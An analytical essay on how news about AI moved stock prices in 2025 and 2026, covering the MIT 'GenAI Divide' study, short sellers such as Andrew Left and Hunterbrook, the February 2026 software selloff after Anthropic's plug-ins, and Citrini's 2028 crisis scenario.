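*The GenAI Divide* (2025) came from Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab that works on infrastructure for AI agents. It put companies' spending on generative AI at $30–40 billion and claimed that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Its lead author, Aditya Challapally, and his colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Smith instead gives figures of 150 interviews and 350 survey responses.

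The 5 per cent that succeeded come from a count of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

| Share of organisations that had | General chatbots | AI tools built for a particular task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated the tool | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented it successfully | 40% | 5% |

A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The other 95 per cent of organisations consisted of 40 per cent that never looked into such a tool, 40 per cent that looked but ran no pilot, and 15 per cent that ran a pilot without success. The failure rate among organisations that piloted a task-specific tool was therefore 75 per cent. General chatbots succeeded in 80 per cent of the organisations that piloted them.

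Even the 5 per cent is imprecise. The researchers relied on what people told them, not company accounts, and called their figures "directionally accurate". If the 5 per cent came from the 52 organisations covered by the interviews, it represents about three of them, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 per cent.

Most people first saw the number in a headline. Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report*, a Fortune magazine article, that 95 per cent of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. That was wrong by the study's own numbers, but Challapally and his colleagues had invited the mistake. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes their statement that "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value". This third definition of success is demanding, because a pilot that saved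 a company $200,000 a year would not meet it even if it was profitable.

The headline figure of 95 per cent also excluded any benefit from employees' unofficial use of chatbots, because it covered only formal investments. Workers at more than 90 per cent of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40 per cent of companies had official subscriptions, according to Fortune (2025).

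Challapally blamed the failures mainly on tools that did not learn from feedback or fit into a company's routines, and his group was working on agents meant to do better. He also found that tools bought from outside suppliers reached regular use about twice as often as tools companies built themselves, which was good news for suppliers such as Palantir.

### Five explanations for one Tuesday

Estrada's article appeared at 6:54 a.m. on Monday 18 August, more than two and a half hours before the New York market opened. Nvidia's shares rose slightly that day. If the study contained important information about the demand for AI, professional investors ignored it for a whole trading session. They may have needed another day to notice it, as they had needed a week with DeepSeek, but that explanation depends on attention, and the study was dated July.

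The study also poorly explains the differences between companies. Microsoft sells AI assistants to the kind of company Challapally interviewed, yet its shares fell by only about 1.4 per cent. Palantir had reported two weeks earlier that its revenue from American businesses had nearly doubled in a year. That is much better evidence about its customers' satisfaction than a survey mostly about other suppliers' products.

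Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said the previous Thursday that he thought investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and compared the mood with the dot-com bubble of the 1990s. His comment that AI was also the most important thing to happen in a very long time got less attention. An AI executive who depends on investors' money has little reason to call them overexcited, so the remark deserved some weight. But Nvidia's share price at Monday's close was almost exactly what it had been before reporters published the remark. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, suggested that his words had deepened Tuesday's fall, but the only evidence for this is that the fall came after them.

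Andrew Left, a short seller who publishes as Citron Research, had meanwhile attacked Palantir. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, or 17 times the revenue it expected in 2026. Left applied the same multiple to Palantir's expected revenue of $5.6 billion and got about $95 billion, or $40 a share. The shares had closed on Monday at $174. Left used public numbers and showed only that Palantir was much more expensive than OpenAI relative to expected revenue. His attack can explain why Palantir fell furthest, but not why SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, fell more than 7 per cent. Palantir's shares had also dropped on each of the four previous trading days, by about 7 per cent in total.

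High valuations best explain which shares fell. Palantir's price had more than doubled since January and stood at hundreds of times its yearly profit, so a small loss of confidence in its growth could justify a large fall. Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush wrote in a note that day, quoted by Nolan, that investors were worried about a correction, with valuation "front and center". But high valuations don't explain the timing well, because the same shares had been just as expensive on Monday.

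Investors were also waiting for a speech on Friday by Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, that might signal whether interest rates would fall. Higher rates especially hurt the shares of companies whose profits are expected far in the future, so some people could have sold risky shares early in the week. But a general fear about rates should have pushed down a wider range of shares, and the Dow ended Tuesday almost unchanged.

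Most likely, very expensive shares were already falling and several gloomy stories gave their owners a reason to sell. The MIT study may have been one of those stories, but it seems very unlikely to have been the main one.

Journalists had to name a cause for the fall by the next morning. Fortune published two articles on Wednesday 20 August. Nolan's, at 9:20, put the MIT study first and Altman second. Smith's, at 11:27, opened with Left and mentioned the study later. Both were reasonable guesses, since no reporter can ask the sellers of millions of shares why they sold. But warnings about an AI bubble were so common in 2025 that a reporter could find one for almost any day when shares fell. If a warning appeared on six days out of ten, six falls out of ten would follow one even if nobody traded on the warnings. When Nvidia rose on Monday, nobody wrote that evening that it had risen despite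 the MIT study.

Real news about demand, which was easier to recognise, came at the end of the month, when the chip designer Marvell forecast that its data-centre revenue would not grow in the next quarter. Its shares fell 19 per cent the next day (Edwards, 2025, *Tech stocks head south*). Palantir's shares recovered and closed at a record $207 on 3 November, 31 per cent above their price after the August fall.

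### Michael Burry's options and his accounting argument

That same Monday, 3 November, a regulatory filing showed that Michael Burry's fund had bet against Palantir and Nvidia. Burry became famous for betting against American mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The next day Palantir fell 8 per cent and Nvidia 4 per cent.

Headlines put the Palantir bet at $912 million. Burry had bought put options, which give their owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. The filing valued them at the full price of the 5 million shares they covered, about $182 each. Burry explained on X that he had paid $1.84 a share, or $9.2 million in total, for the right to sell Palantir at $50 in 2027. The bet was about a hundredth of the headline figure. It was also old, because the filing listed what the fund had owned on 30 September.

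Burry's filing was not the only news that could have moved share prices that week. Palantir had published its quarterly results on Monday evening, with revenue up 63 per cent, and on Tuesday the heads of two large American banks warned that the stock market could soon fall by 10 per cent or more. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told CNBC that betting against the two firms named in the filing was "batshit crazy". By the end of November, Palantir's shares were 19 per cent below their record high.

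On 10 November, Burry argued that the largest technology companies would overstate their profits by spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. A company that buys chips subtracts their cost from its profit over the years it expects to use them, which accountants call depreciation. If it buys $30 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, it subtracts $5 billion a year. If the chips wear out or become obsolete after three years, it should have subtracted $10 billion a year, so its reported profit was $5 billion too high in each of those years. Burry estimated that these companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

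The lifetimes that companies assumed for their chips were already in their annual reports. Burry added the calculation and the opinion that chips become obsolete in two or three years. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers used lifetimes of four to six years because chips really did last that long, and that older models were still in heavy use. It also pointed out that Burry had overstated its spending on its own shares. Who is right depends on how much money a three-year-old chip can still earn, which neither Burry's post nor Nvidia's memo could settle.

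Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent the day after the post, but SoftBank had just disclosed that it had sold its whole stake in the company for $5.8 billion. Meta's shares fell by less than 1 per cent, although Burry expected its profits to be overstated by a fifth in 2028. If investors had been acting on his argument, Meta's shares should have fallen more than those of Nvidia, which sold it the chips. Nvidia ended November about 11 per cent below its price on the day of the post, after further bad news, including reports that Meta was interested in buying Google's chips.

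### Hunterbrook and AMD

The timing is much clearer for AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips. Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated fund had sold AMD's shares short, published a report on the company at 10:27 a.m. on 19 November 2026. The shares had reached $555.01 that morning. They fell as low as $470.56 and closed at $489.19, 7.7 per cent below the previous day's close, according to Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion*.

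Hunterbrook had examined software updates published by IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker that the US government had put on its export blacklist in March 2025. It found at least six versions of AMD's firmware, the code that starts up a server's processor, that dated from after the blacklisting. Hunterbrook concluded that AMD was as exposed to limits on chip sales to China as Nvidia. AMD replied that the claims misrepresented its business.

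The firmware was new evidence, but it supported a narrower claim than many sellers may have assumed. China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026) noted that Hunterbrook had not established how the code reached IEIT, whether AMD had supplied it, or whether anyone had the required licence. Hunterbrook conceded that its records did not prove a violation of export law. AMD's accounts showed its dependence on China, which brought in 22.4 per cent of its revenue in fiscal 2025.

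If losing all that business would have cut AMD's value by the same 22.4 per cent, a fall of 7.7 per cent means that investors raised the chance of losing it by about 34 percentage points. That is a large increase given that the firmware's origin was unknown. But other things were also pushing the price down. Anthropic's shares began trading that day, and small investors sold AMD to buy them. The whole market also fell from a strong opening to its lowest close in months.

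AMD was so volatile that the closing price alone is weak evidence of Hunterbrook's effect. Phillips counted five falls of 7 per cent or more in 15 trading days. The sudden drop after 10:27 makes it likely that Hunterbrook moved the price. The shares recovered part of that drop by the close, but then fell another 3.4 per cent in evening trading.

### Do short sellers inform the market or frighten it?

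Research supports both answers, depending on the kind of author. The small investors in Ljungqvist and Qian's study published detailed evidence under names that readers could check, and the shares they attacked kept falling for months. A temporary panic would have faded by then. Part of the decline may have happened anyway, because these investors may have been good at choosing overvalued companies.

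Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, found nearly the opposite in *Short and Distort* (2020). He collected 1,720 negative articles that pseudonymous authors published about medium-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell after the articles and then rebounded sharply. Unusual options trading around publication suggested that some authors were betting on the fall and then taking their profits. Mitts put the total mispricing at more than $20 billion, or about $12 million an article.

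Reputation may explain the difference. If an author attacks a sound company under a known name, fewer people will believe that author next time, whereas someone using a pseudonym can switch to a new one. But a good reputation also makes a quick profit possible. If thousands of people sell as soon as a famous short seller posts, the short seller can buy back the shares within the hour and profit even if the price later recovers. How long authors keep their positions is therefore a better sign of their confidence than the size of their bets.

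### Opinion and manipulation in US law

American law lets people bet against a company and then publish their reasons, even if those reasons are harsh or turn out to be wrong. The main fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids them to deceive investors with a false statement about something important or with a half-truth, which misleads because of what it leaves out. Prosecutors must also prove intent. A fabricated report clearly breaks this rule, but an honest forecast that proves mistaken is not fraud. It is harder to decide whether authors deceive anyone when they publish a defensible opinion while planning to trade against it.

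A Los Angeles jury convicted Left in June 2026 of one count of running a fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four others. The charges concerned trades between 2018 and 2023, so they did not cover his comments on Palantir, which he made after prosecutors had charged him.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* gives Left's trading in Nvidia as one example. In November 2018 Left asked a fund manager, "Do you want to make some fast money", and suggested building a case for the shares from other analysts' notes. He bought options that would pay off within three days if the price rose. Then, with the shares trading at about $144, he tweeted that Citron was buying Nvidia and expected the price to reach $165 before $120. Less than two hours later he sold everything he had bought before the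 tweet, at $150 to $151, for a profit of at least $960,000. Nvidia closed at $154 and was back at $144 the next day.

This is one of the clearest reversals in the record of online posts, yet the forecast came true. Nvidia's shares fell to a low of about $124 that December and passed $165 the following March. The law firm Fenwick stressed that the government's case did not depend on Left's reports being untrue. The deception lay in what he let readers believe about his own trading. Left replied that "There were no false statements", according to The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*.

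Andrew Left's disclaimers had warned that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that he already knew he would trade and should have said so, and the judge told the jury to consider whether the omission was a half-truth. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objects that the judge took this idea from a Supreme Court case about companies' statements to their shareholders, and that a commentator owes strangers on social media no such duty. His firm has nevertheless changed its disclaimer, as Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reported. It now tells readers that it intends to start closing most, "possibly all", of its position on publication.

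Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, warned in Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* that the verdict would scare short sellers into silence. That would be a loss if Ljungqvist and Qian are right about the better short sellers. But an investor with solid evidence can still publish it and disclose a plan to sell quickly, so the verdict mainly threatens those whose profit depends on readers not knowing the plan.

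The case was still open in late August 2026. The jury had filled in an outdated form and found Left guilty of an extra charge that was not part of the trial, and his lawyers had asked for a mistrial because of the error (Bloomberg Law, *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error*, 2026). The judge had set sentencing for 31 August, and Left planned to appeal.

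## AI product announcements and the fall in software shares, February 2026

The companies that announced AI products in February 2026 only wanted to attract customers, unlike short sellers, who publish because they want a price to fall. At least one chief executive was astonished when shares across his industry fell sharply after his press release.

On five days between 3 and 20 February, investors sold shares in one industry after another following news of an AI product that might do some of that industry's work. The table shows some of the largest falls at the close of trading. The figures for legal companies come from CNN (2026); those for insurance brokers from Hughes (2026), *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*; those for wealth managers from Tiger Brokers, *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI*; those for freight from Dezember and Berger, *Meet the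 Former Karaoke Company That Sank Trucking Stocks*; and those in the last row from CSIS, *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, and SiliconANGLE (2026).

| Day | Product | Announcer | Falls at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 February | Plug-ins for legal and other office work, released on 30 January | Anthropic, maker of the Claude models | LegalZoom 19.7%, Thomson Reuters 15.8%, RELX 14% |
| Monday 9 February | ChatGPT app that compares car insurance | Insurify, a private online agency | Willis Towers Watson 12%, Gallagher 9.9%, Aon 9.3% |
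| Tuesday 10 February | Tax-planning tool for financial advisers | Altruist, a private brokerage founded in 2018 | Raymond James 8.8%, LPL 8.3%, Schwab 7.4% |
| Thursday 12 February | Software that reduces empty lorry journeys | Algorhythm, worth less than $3 million | Landstar 16%, C.H. Robinson 15%, Expeditors 13% |
| Friday 20 February | Scanner for security flaws in code | Anthropic | JFrog nearly 25%, Cloudflare 8%, CrowdStrike 8% |

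### Anthropic's plug-ins

Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released in January, is an agent, a program that does multi-step office work using a person's own files. On Friday 30 January, Anthropic added 11 free plug-ins that adapt it to particular jobs. The legal plug-in reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance, according to Anthropic's *Personalizzare Cowork con i plugin*. Anthropic was by far the largest of the companies that announced AI products in February. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, records that it raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion and had sales running at $14 billion a year.

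The heavy selling came two trading days after the release. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) covered the plug-ins on Friday, and the trade website Artificial Lawyer, which published *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026), wrote about the legal plug-in on Monday morning. On Tuesday shares fell steeply before the US market opened, and traders attributed the fall to a page on Anthropic's website, according to Easton, Ren and Reinicke's *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services*. By 12:30 in London, RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, was down 11 per cent, Sharecast News (2026) reported. As with DeepSeek, specialists had the facts before most investors reacted, though this time the delay was days instead of a week.

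Software shares were already weak. A fund that tracks them had lost 15 per cent in January, its worst month since 2008, and Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) had linked falls that month to the first release of Cowork. Only 71 per cent of the software companies in the S&P 500 had beaten revenue forecasts that earnings season, compared with 85 per cent across technology. *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* (Marchese, 2026) noted that a Canadian bank had cut its target price for shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, from C$300 to C$190 that week. These are good reasons for a poor month, but they don't explain why shares in legal publishers in three countries fell by similar amounts on the same Tuesday.

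The selling continued on Wednesday. By then, the S&P 500's software index had lost nearly 13 per cent in five sessions, in a week when the S&P 500 itself set a record, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026). On Thursday, Anthropic released an updated Claude for financial analysis, and shares in financial-service companies also fell, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026).

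### Insurance, wealth management, freight and cybersecurity

According to Ross (2026), Insurify's app had been available in ChatGPT since 3 February, but the company announced it only before the market opened on Monday 9 February. Willis Towers Watson's shares then had their worst day since November 2008, although the S&P 500 rose by 0.5 per cent, as Divine pointed out in *Stock Shock*. Journalists disagreed about the cause. Alpert, in *The Latest AI Selloff*, blamed a different ChatGPT app, the Spanish insurer Tuio's app for home insurance. Both apps were for households, while the large brokers arrange complicated cover for businesses. Giorgos Zacharia, a co-founder of Insurify who had little reason to play down his own product, told Ross that the fall was possibly an "overreaction".

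Altruist runs client accounts for independent financial advisers. Its new tool reads a client's tax forms and payslips and drafts a tax strategy, according to Bhandari's *US brokerages fall as AI-driven rout extends to financials*. Advisers had been able to buy similar tools for years, as Digital Wealth News' *Advisor Tech Talk (Week of 2/17/26)* (2026) pointed out, yet wealth managers lost more than $20 billion in market value the day Altruist announced the tool. Many sellers apparently thought it threatened human advisers, but they are its customers. A better reason to sell was that Altruist competes with Schwab and LPL for advisers' business, but one tax feature is weak evidence that Altruist will win much of that business.

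On 11 February, shares in the property-services companies CBRE and Cushman & Wakefield had their largest one-day falls since 2020, with no clear trigger, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’*.

Algorhythm Holdings sold karaoke machines until it moved into freight. Shortly before trading opened on Thursday, it announced that its software was helping customers to raise freight volumes by 300 to 400 per cent without adding operational staff. It had no American customers for the software. So many people tried to download the accompanying 10-page paper that the company's website crashed, and Dezember and Berger reported that few could read it. Shares in 17 of the 20 companies in the Dow Jones transport index fell, and those 17 companies together lost $17.4 billion in market value. That was nearly 6,000 times Algorhythm's own value, or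 2,900 times using SupplyChainBrain's figure of $6 million for the company.

On Friday 20 February, Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, which scans code for security flaws, ranks them by severity and suggests fixes for people to review. It was available only as a limited preview, and OpenAI had released a similar tool about four months earlier. Investors reacted within the same trading session. JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software components, fell about three times as far as CrowdStrike, which mainly defends computers against intruders. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026), Barclays found the selling "incongruent" because the scanner did not compete with any company Barclays covered. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* considered the reaction both accurate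 and overreaching, and treated JFrog's fall as the clearest signal. Security shares fell again on Monday 23 February, and IBM's shares also fell that day after another Anthropic post.

### How a small cut in growth becomes a large fall in price

The growth formula used earlier assumes that growth never changes, so it cannot separate the next few years from the distant future. Suppose a software company will earn $4 a share next year and pays all its profits to shareholders. Investors expect profits to grow by 10 per cent a year until year five and by 5 per cent a year after that, and they want a return of 9 per cent.

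The present value of a profit in year n is that profit divided by 1.09ⁿ. Next year's $4 is worth $3.67 today, and the first five years' profits are worth $18.69. Profit in year six will be $6.15. Under the growth formula, all profits from year six on are worth 6.15 / (0.09 − 0.05), or about $154 in year five, which is about $100 today.

Now suppose a demonstration of AI leads investors to lower their forecast of long-run growth from 5 per cent to 4, without changing their forecasts for the next five years.

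| Value today of | With 5% long-run growth | With 4% long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Profits in years one to five | $18.69 | $18.69 |
| Profits from year six | $99.91 | $79.17 |
| Share price | $118.60 | $97.86 |

The price falls by 17 per cent, slightly more than Thomson Reuters shares fell on 3 February. Analysts' standard forecasts cover three to five years, so a fall of this size could be reasonable even if no analyst changed a published forecast.

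It is harder to say whether the plug-ins justified such a cut. Investors already knew that AI could review contracts. The start-ups Harvey and Legora sold tools for it, and investors had been funding legal AI for more than two years. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI May Make Analyst Groupthink Even Worse*, judged the specialists' tools more effective than Anthropic's. What was new was Anthropic's entry into the market, which Legal IT Insider, in *Anthropic unveils Claude legal plugin and causes market meltdown*, considered significant because the company was moving from supplying models to owning the finished product. A rich company that makes its own models can afford to give away a tool that others need to sell.

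AI may also reduce the number of people who use software. Many software companies charge for each user, and Jonathan McMullan of the fund manager Schroders argued in Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) that AI threatens this model by letting businesses manage with fewer staff. Mark Murphy, an analyst at JP Morgan, thought it an "illogical leap" to expect every company to replace all its important software with its own programs. He was surely right, but growth would slow even if customers only bought fewer licences, or used the threat of building their own tools to negotiate a lower price.

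The companies' mix of businesses provides a rough check on this argument. Legal work brought in about half of Thomson Reuters' revenue. If it also made up half of the company's value, a 15.8 per cent fall in the shares means the legal business lost about a third of its value. At RELX, legal was only the third-largest of four divisions, according to *RELX, Wolters Kluwer Shares Plunge on AI Competition Fears* (Stonor, 2026). It was therefore at most a third of the company, and would have had to lose at least 42 per cent of its value to explain a 14 per cent fall by itself. Investors must have worried about RELX's other businesses too, or sold without looking closely at what it does. The first is plausible, since Anthropic had released plug-ins for data and finance on the same day.

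### Selling without a clear threat

AppLovin, which sells software for advertising, lost 19.7 per cent on 12 February despite reporting a higher quarterly profit than analysts had expected. Its chief executive, Adam Foroughi, complained of "a real disconnect between market sentiment and the reality of our business" (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). The good quarter does not show that the fall was panic. In the example above, a quarter's profit is worth less than 1 per cent of the share price, so it cannot reassure people who are worried about the 2030s. A more serious problem for the information case is that nobody had announced a product aimed at AppLovin that day.

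Freight provides much stronger evidence of herding. Suppose automation would halve the value of C.H. Robinson, a freight broker, and investors had put the chance of this at 10 per cent. A 15 per cent fall in the share price would mean they raised it to more than 38 per cent in a day. They would have done so because of Algorhythm, a company that handled thousands of loads a month in India, while C.H. Robinson handled more than 100,000 shipments a day. Ariel Rosa, an analyst at Citigroup, doubted that Algorhythm would disrupt the industry but thought somebody probably would try. He may be right, but investors had as much reason to think so on Wednesday, before the shares fell.

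C.H. Robinson's shares fell as much as 24 per cent, then recovered part of the loss as traders found out who had written the press release. Some of the early sellers had clearly not checked its source. The shares did not recover the rest by the close, perhaps because the whole market was weak. The Nasdaq 100 lost 2 per cent that day, and gold, silver and cryptocurrencies also fell.

The selling also spread to companies with little connection to the product. Shares in the drug distributors McKesson and Cardinal Health fell by about 4 per cent each on the day of Algorhythm's announcement. Some other falls are easier to explain. Shares in Blue Owl, an investment firm, lost 9.8 per cent on the day the legal publishers fell, but the firm lends heavily to software companies, and those loans become riskier if the borrowers' profits are in doubt.

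In a note on Friday 13 February, quoted by Quartz, Emmanuel Cau of Barclays described the mood as "sell first, think later". David Sekera, a strategist at Morningstar, told Bloomberg that everyone was trying to work out which industry investors would target next. Investors who sell shares in insurance brokers only because they expect others to sell are herding, even if selling avoids a loss.

*A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) described a further sign of confusion among investors, who were selling companies that AI might destroy, but also Amazon and Microsoft because their spending on AI might never pay off. Both fears could come true at once, although Julia Wang of Nomura said they could not. If AI companies compete hard enough, AI could become very useful and very cheap, so that software companies lose profits and the builders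 of AI fail to gain them. Peterson makes the general point that the developer of a productive technology may not capture its returns. In that case the customers would benefit most, but few investors seemed to be looking for them in early February.

Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank took a position between the two sides (Pringle, 2026, *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout*). He argued that investors were right to start separating winners from losers, because as recently as October prices had implied that almost every technology company would gain from AI. But he thought the falls in older industries were overdone. The evidence from individual companies mostly supports him. The case for selling was reasonable for Thomson Reuters and JFrog, weak for the insurance brokers and very poor for freight companies.

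### Why one announcement's effect is hard to isolate

An event study needs a benchmark that the event did not move. In *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), economists at the consultancy Brattle, use the legal plug-in as an example of news that can move the benchmark. Researchers often compare a company's shares with an index of its industry to remove the effect of industry-wide news. If an announcement also hurts the company's competitors, their shares pull the index down, and the comparison removes part of the announcement's own effect.

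On 3 February, the Nasdaq 100 fell by 1.6 per cent and a large software fund by 4.6 per cent, according to Easton and colleagues. If Thomson Reuters normally moves one for one with either benchmark, its abnormal return was −14.2 per cent against the Nasdaq and −11.2 per cent against the fund. The difference of three percentage points may come from unrelated bad news about software, which a researcher should remove. It may also come from the plug-ins' effect on other software companies, in which case removing it makes Thomson Reuters' fall look too small.

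The error can also be in the opposite direction. When Intel announced manufacturing delays in July 2020, shares in its competitor AMD rose. This would have raised an index that included AMD and made Intel's abnormal return look worse than it was.

Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving affected companies out of the index, using only the whole market as a benchmark, or examining intraday prices. These remedies are less useful for February 2026. To leave out the affected companies, a researcher has to know which they are, and people disagree about much of that. Intraday prices help with Algorhythm, whose press release came out just before the fall, but not with plug-ins that had been public since the previous Friday. The events were also too close together. A three-day window around Altruist's announcement includes Insurify's on the Monday and the unexplained fall in property shares on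 the Wednesday.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports share price movements in the three days around 24 February, after Anthropic had promoted Claude for updating old business software. Eight companies that sell such services had an average abnormal return of −6.4 per cent. Sixteen financial companies likely to use old systems averaged −2.6 per cent, although cheaper updates should have helped them. These returns are hard to interpret because the benchmark consisted of seven software and cloud companies, including Salesforce and Adobe, whose own prices were moving with fears about AI.

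*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* measures how closely each company's shares moved with the growth of AI use on OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026, so its results don't rely on any single announcement. The fifth of companies whose shares moved most closely with AI use later returned 0.60 per cent a week more than the fifth at the other end. The gap was still 0.34 per cent without the weeks in which leading laboratories released models. Investors therefore seem to have separated likely winners from likely losers gradually. This fits a slow revision of profit forecasts better than a series of one-day panics, though lasting enthusiasm for apparent winners could produce the same pattern.

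### Share prices and customers afterwards

Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each regained just over 1 per cent on 4 February. In late February, Thomson Reuters had still not recovered much of its loss, according to TechFinitive's *Anthropic keeps panicking investors with new features*. *Insurance Brokers Plunge on AI Fears* (2026), a sponsored article in Leader's Edge, reported that most insurance brokers' shares were still below their earlier highs on 24 March and described the selling as a reflex. Because shares did not fully rebound, the selling was probably not just a brief panic, but investors may still have made a lasting mistake.

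Insurify gained customers from ChatGPT. It reported that the share of its new customers who said they found it through AI conversations rose from 0.15 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 5.7 per cent in the first half of 2026. But people who compare car insurance online were rarely customers of Aon or Willis Towers Watson, so this growth is little evidence that the large brokers lost business.

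*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found little sign that American companies were replacing purchased software with their own. Packaged software rose from 46.3 per cent of software investment in 2022 to 49.6 per cent in 2025, while software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent. However, these official figures value in-house software by what its developers are paid, so they miss any increase in what the same staff can build with AI. They also end before the February falls. More recent figures show that employment at software publishers in August 2026 was less than 2 per cent below its 2022 peak.

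In a survey of developers, 18.6 per cent said the software they built in-house was replacing a paid supplier. *The Customer Is the Builder* treats this as a small number, but it matters more to shareholders because one percentage point of long-run growth was worth 17 per cent of the share price in the example.

None of this shows that the sellers were wrong. In that example, optimists and pessimists about AI expect the same profits for the first five years. Both groups expected steady sales in 2026, so steady sales are almost no help in deciding which group was right. A wave of cancelled contracts would have been much more informative, because it would have meant that the damage came sooner than even the pessimists expected.

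## The Citrini essay about a 2028 crisis, February 2026

On Monday 23 February 2026, the next trading day after the fall in security shares, the American market fell after the publication of an essay that contained no product announcement or new facts. The investment research firm Citrini Research had published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Substack, a newsletter platform, at 2:22 p.m. New York time on Sunday. The essay is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 per cent from its peak.

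James van Geelen, who founded Citrini in 2023, wrote the essay with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur, investor and former analyst at the hedge fund Citadel, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. They described it in the preface as "a scenario, not a prediction". Van Geelen put the scenario's probability at 10 to 15 per cent in the Odd Lots interview *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026).

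Citrini's Substack page lists more than 67,000 subscribers, but far more people came across the essay on X. Baseline Crypto's *Is the global intelligence crisis a crypto opportunity* reported over 22 million views there, and Odd Lots put the total at about 30 million by 28 February. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so surely far fewer people read the whole essay, which is several thousand words long.

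Many of them were already worried. Earlier that month Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, had published another viral essay, warning that AI would soon change other office jobs as much as it had changed programming.

### From cheap software to unpaid mortgages

Van Geelen and Shah began with software companies. In their scenario, AI makes programs so easy to write that customers can threaten to build their own. One buyer uses this threat to turn a planned 5 per cent price rise into a 30 per cent discount. When customers cut 15 per cent of their staff, software companies lose 15 per cent of their user licences. The software companies respond by cutting their own staff and spending the savings on more AI.

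In the essay's scenario, middlemen suffer next. People let AI agents shop for them, and the agents compare prices across apps instead of defaulting to a familiar one. DoorDash, the largest American food delivery company, loses business to dozens of cheap competitors. Agents also avoid the 2 to 3 per cent fee on card payments by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Mastercard's shares fall 9 per cent in a day. American Express does worst because it relies on both card fees and spending by well-paid office workers.

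The job losses then reduce spending. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so van Geelen and Shah estimated that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. Weak sales would normally lead companies to invest less, but in the scenario they buy more AI because it saves them money. In one example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, which lowers its total costs by $15 million. Van Geelen and Shah called this a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

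In the last step, borrowers stop paying. The first defaults are on loans that private lenders made to finance buyouts of software companies, partly with the savings of people who bought annuities from life insurers. Then homeowners with excellent credit records lose the salaries on which their mortgages were based, which threatens the $13 trillion mortgage market.

AI companies do well for most of the scenario. Nvidia continues to report record revenue, and the economies of Taiwan and South Korea outperform because they supply the hardware. A reader who believed the scenario would have had little reason to sell chip shares.

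### The falls on Monday

The Dow fell by about 800 points, or 1.7 per cent, and the main fund of software shares lost 4.75 per cent. Shares in payment and delivery companies named in the essay also fell, and banks had their worst session since April 2025, according to Oninvest. The total in Literary Hub's *This week, the stock market lost $200 billion over a short story* is about a third of what Nvidia alone lost in one day in January 2025.

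The essay came out while the market was closed, so Monday's opening prices reflected both it and the rest of the weekend's news. The Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, Trump had responded with new ones, and the European Union had suspended consideration of its trade deal with the United States. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Krugman listed these events and the fear of an American attack on Iran as reasons investors were uneasy.

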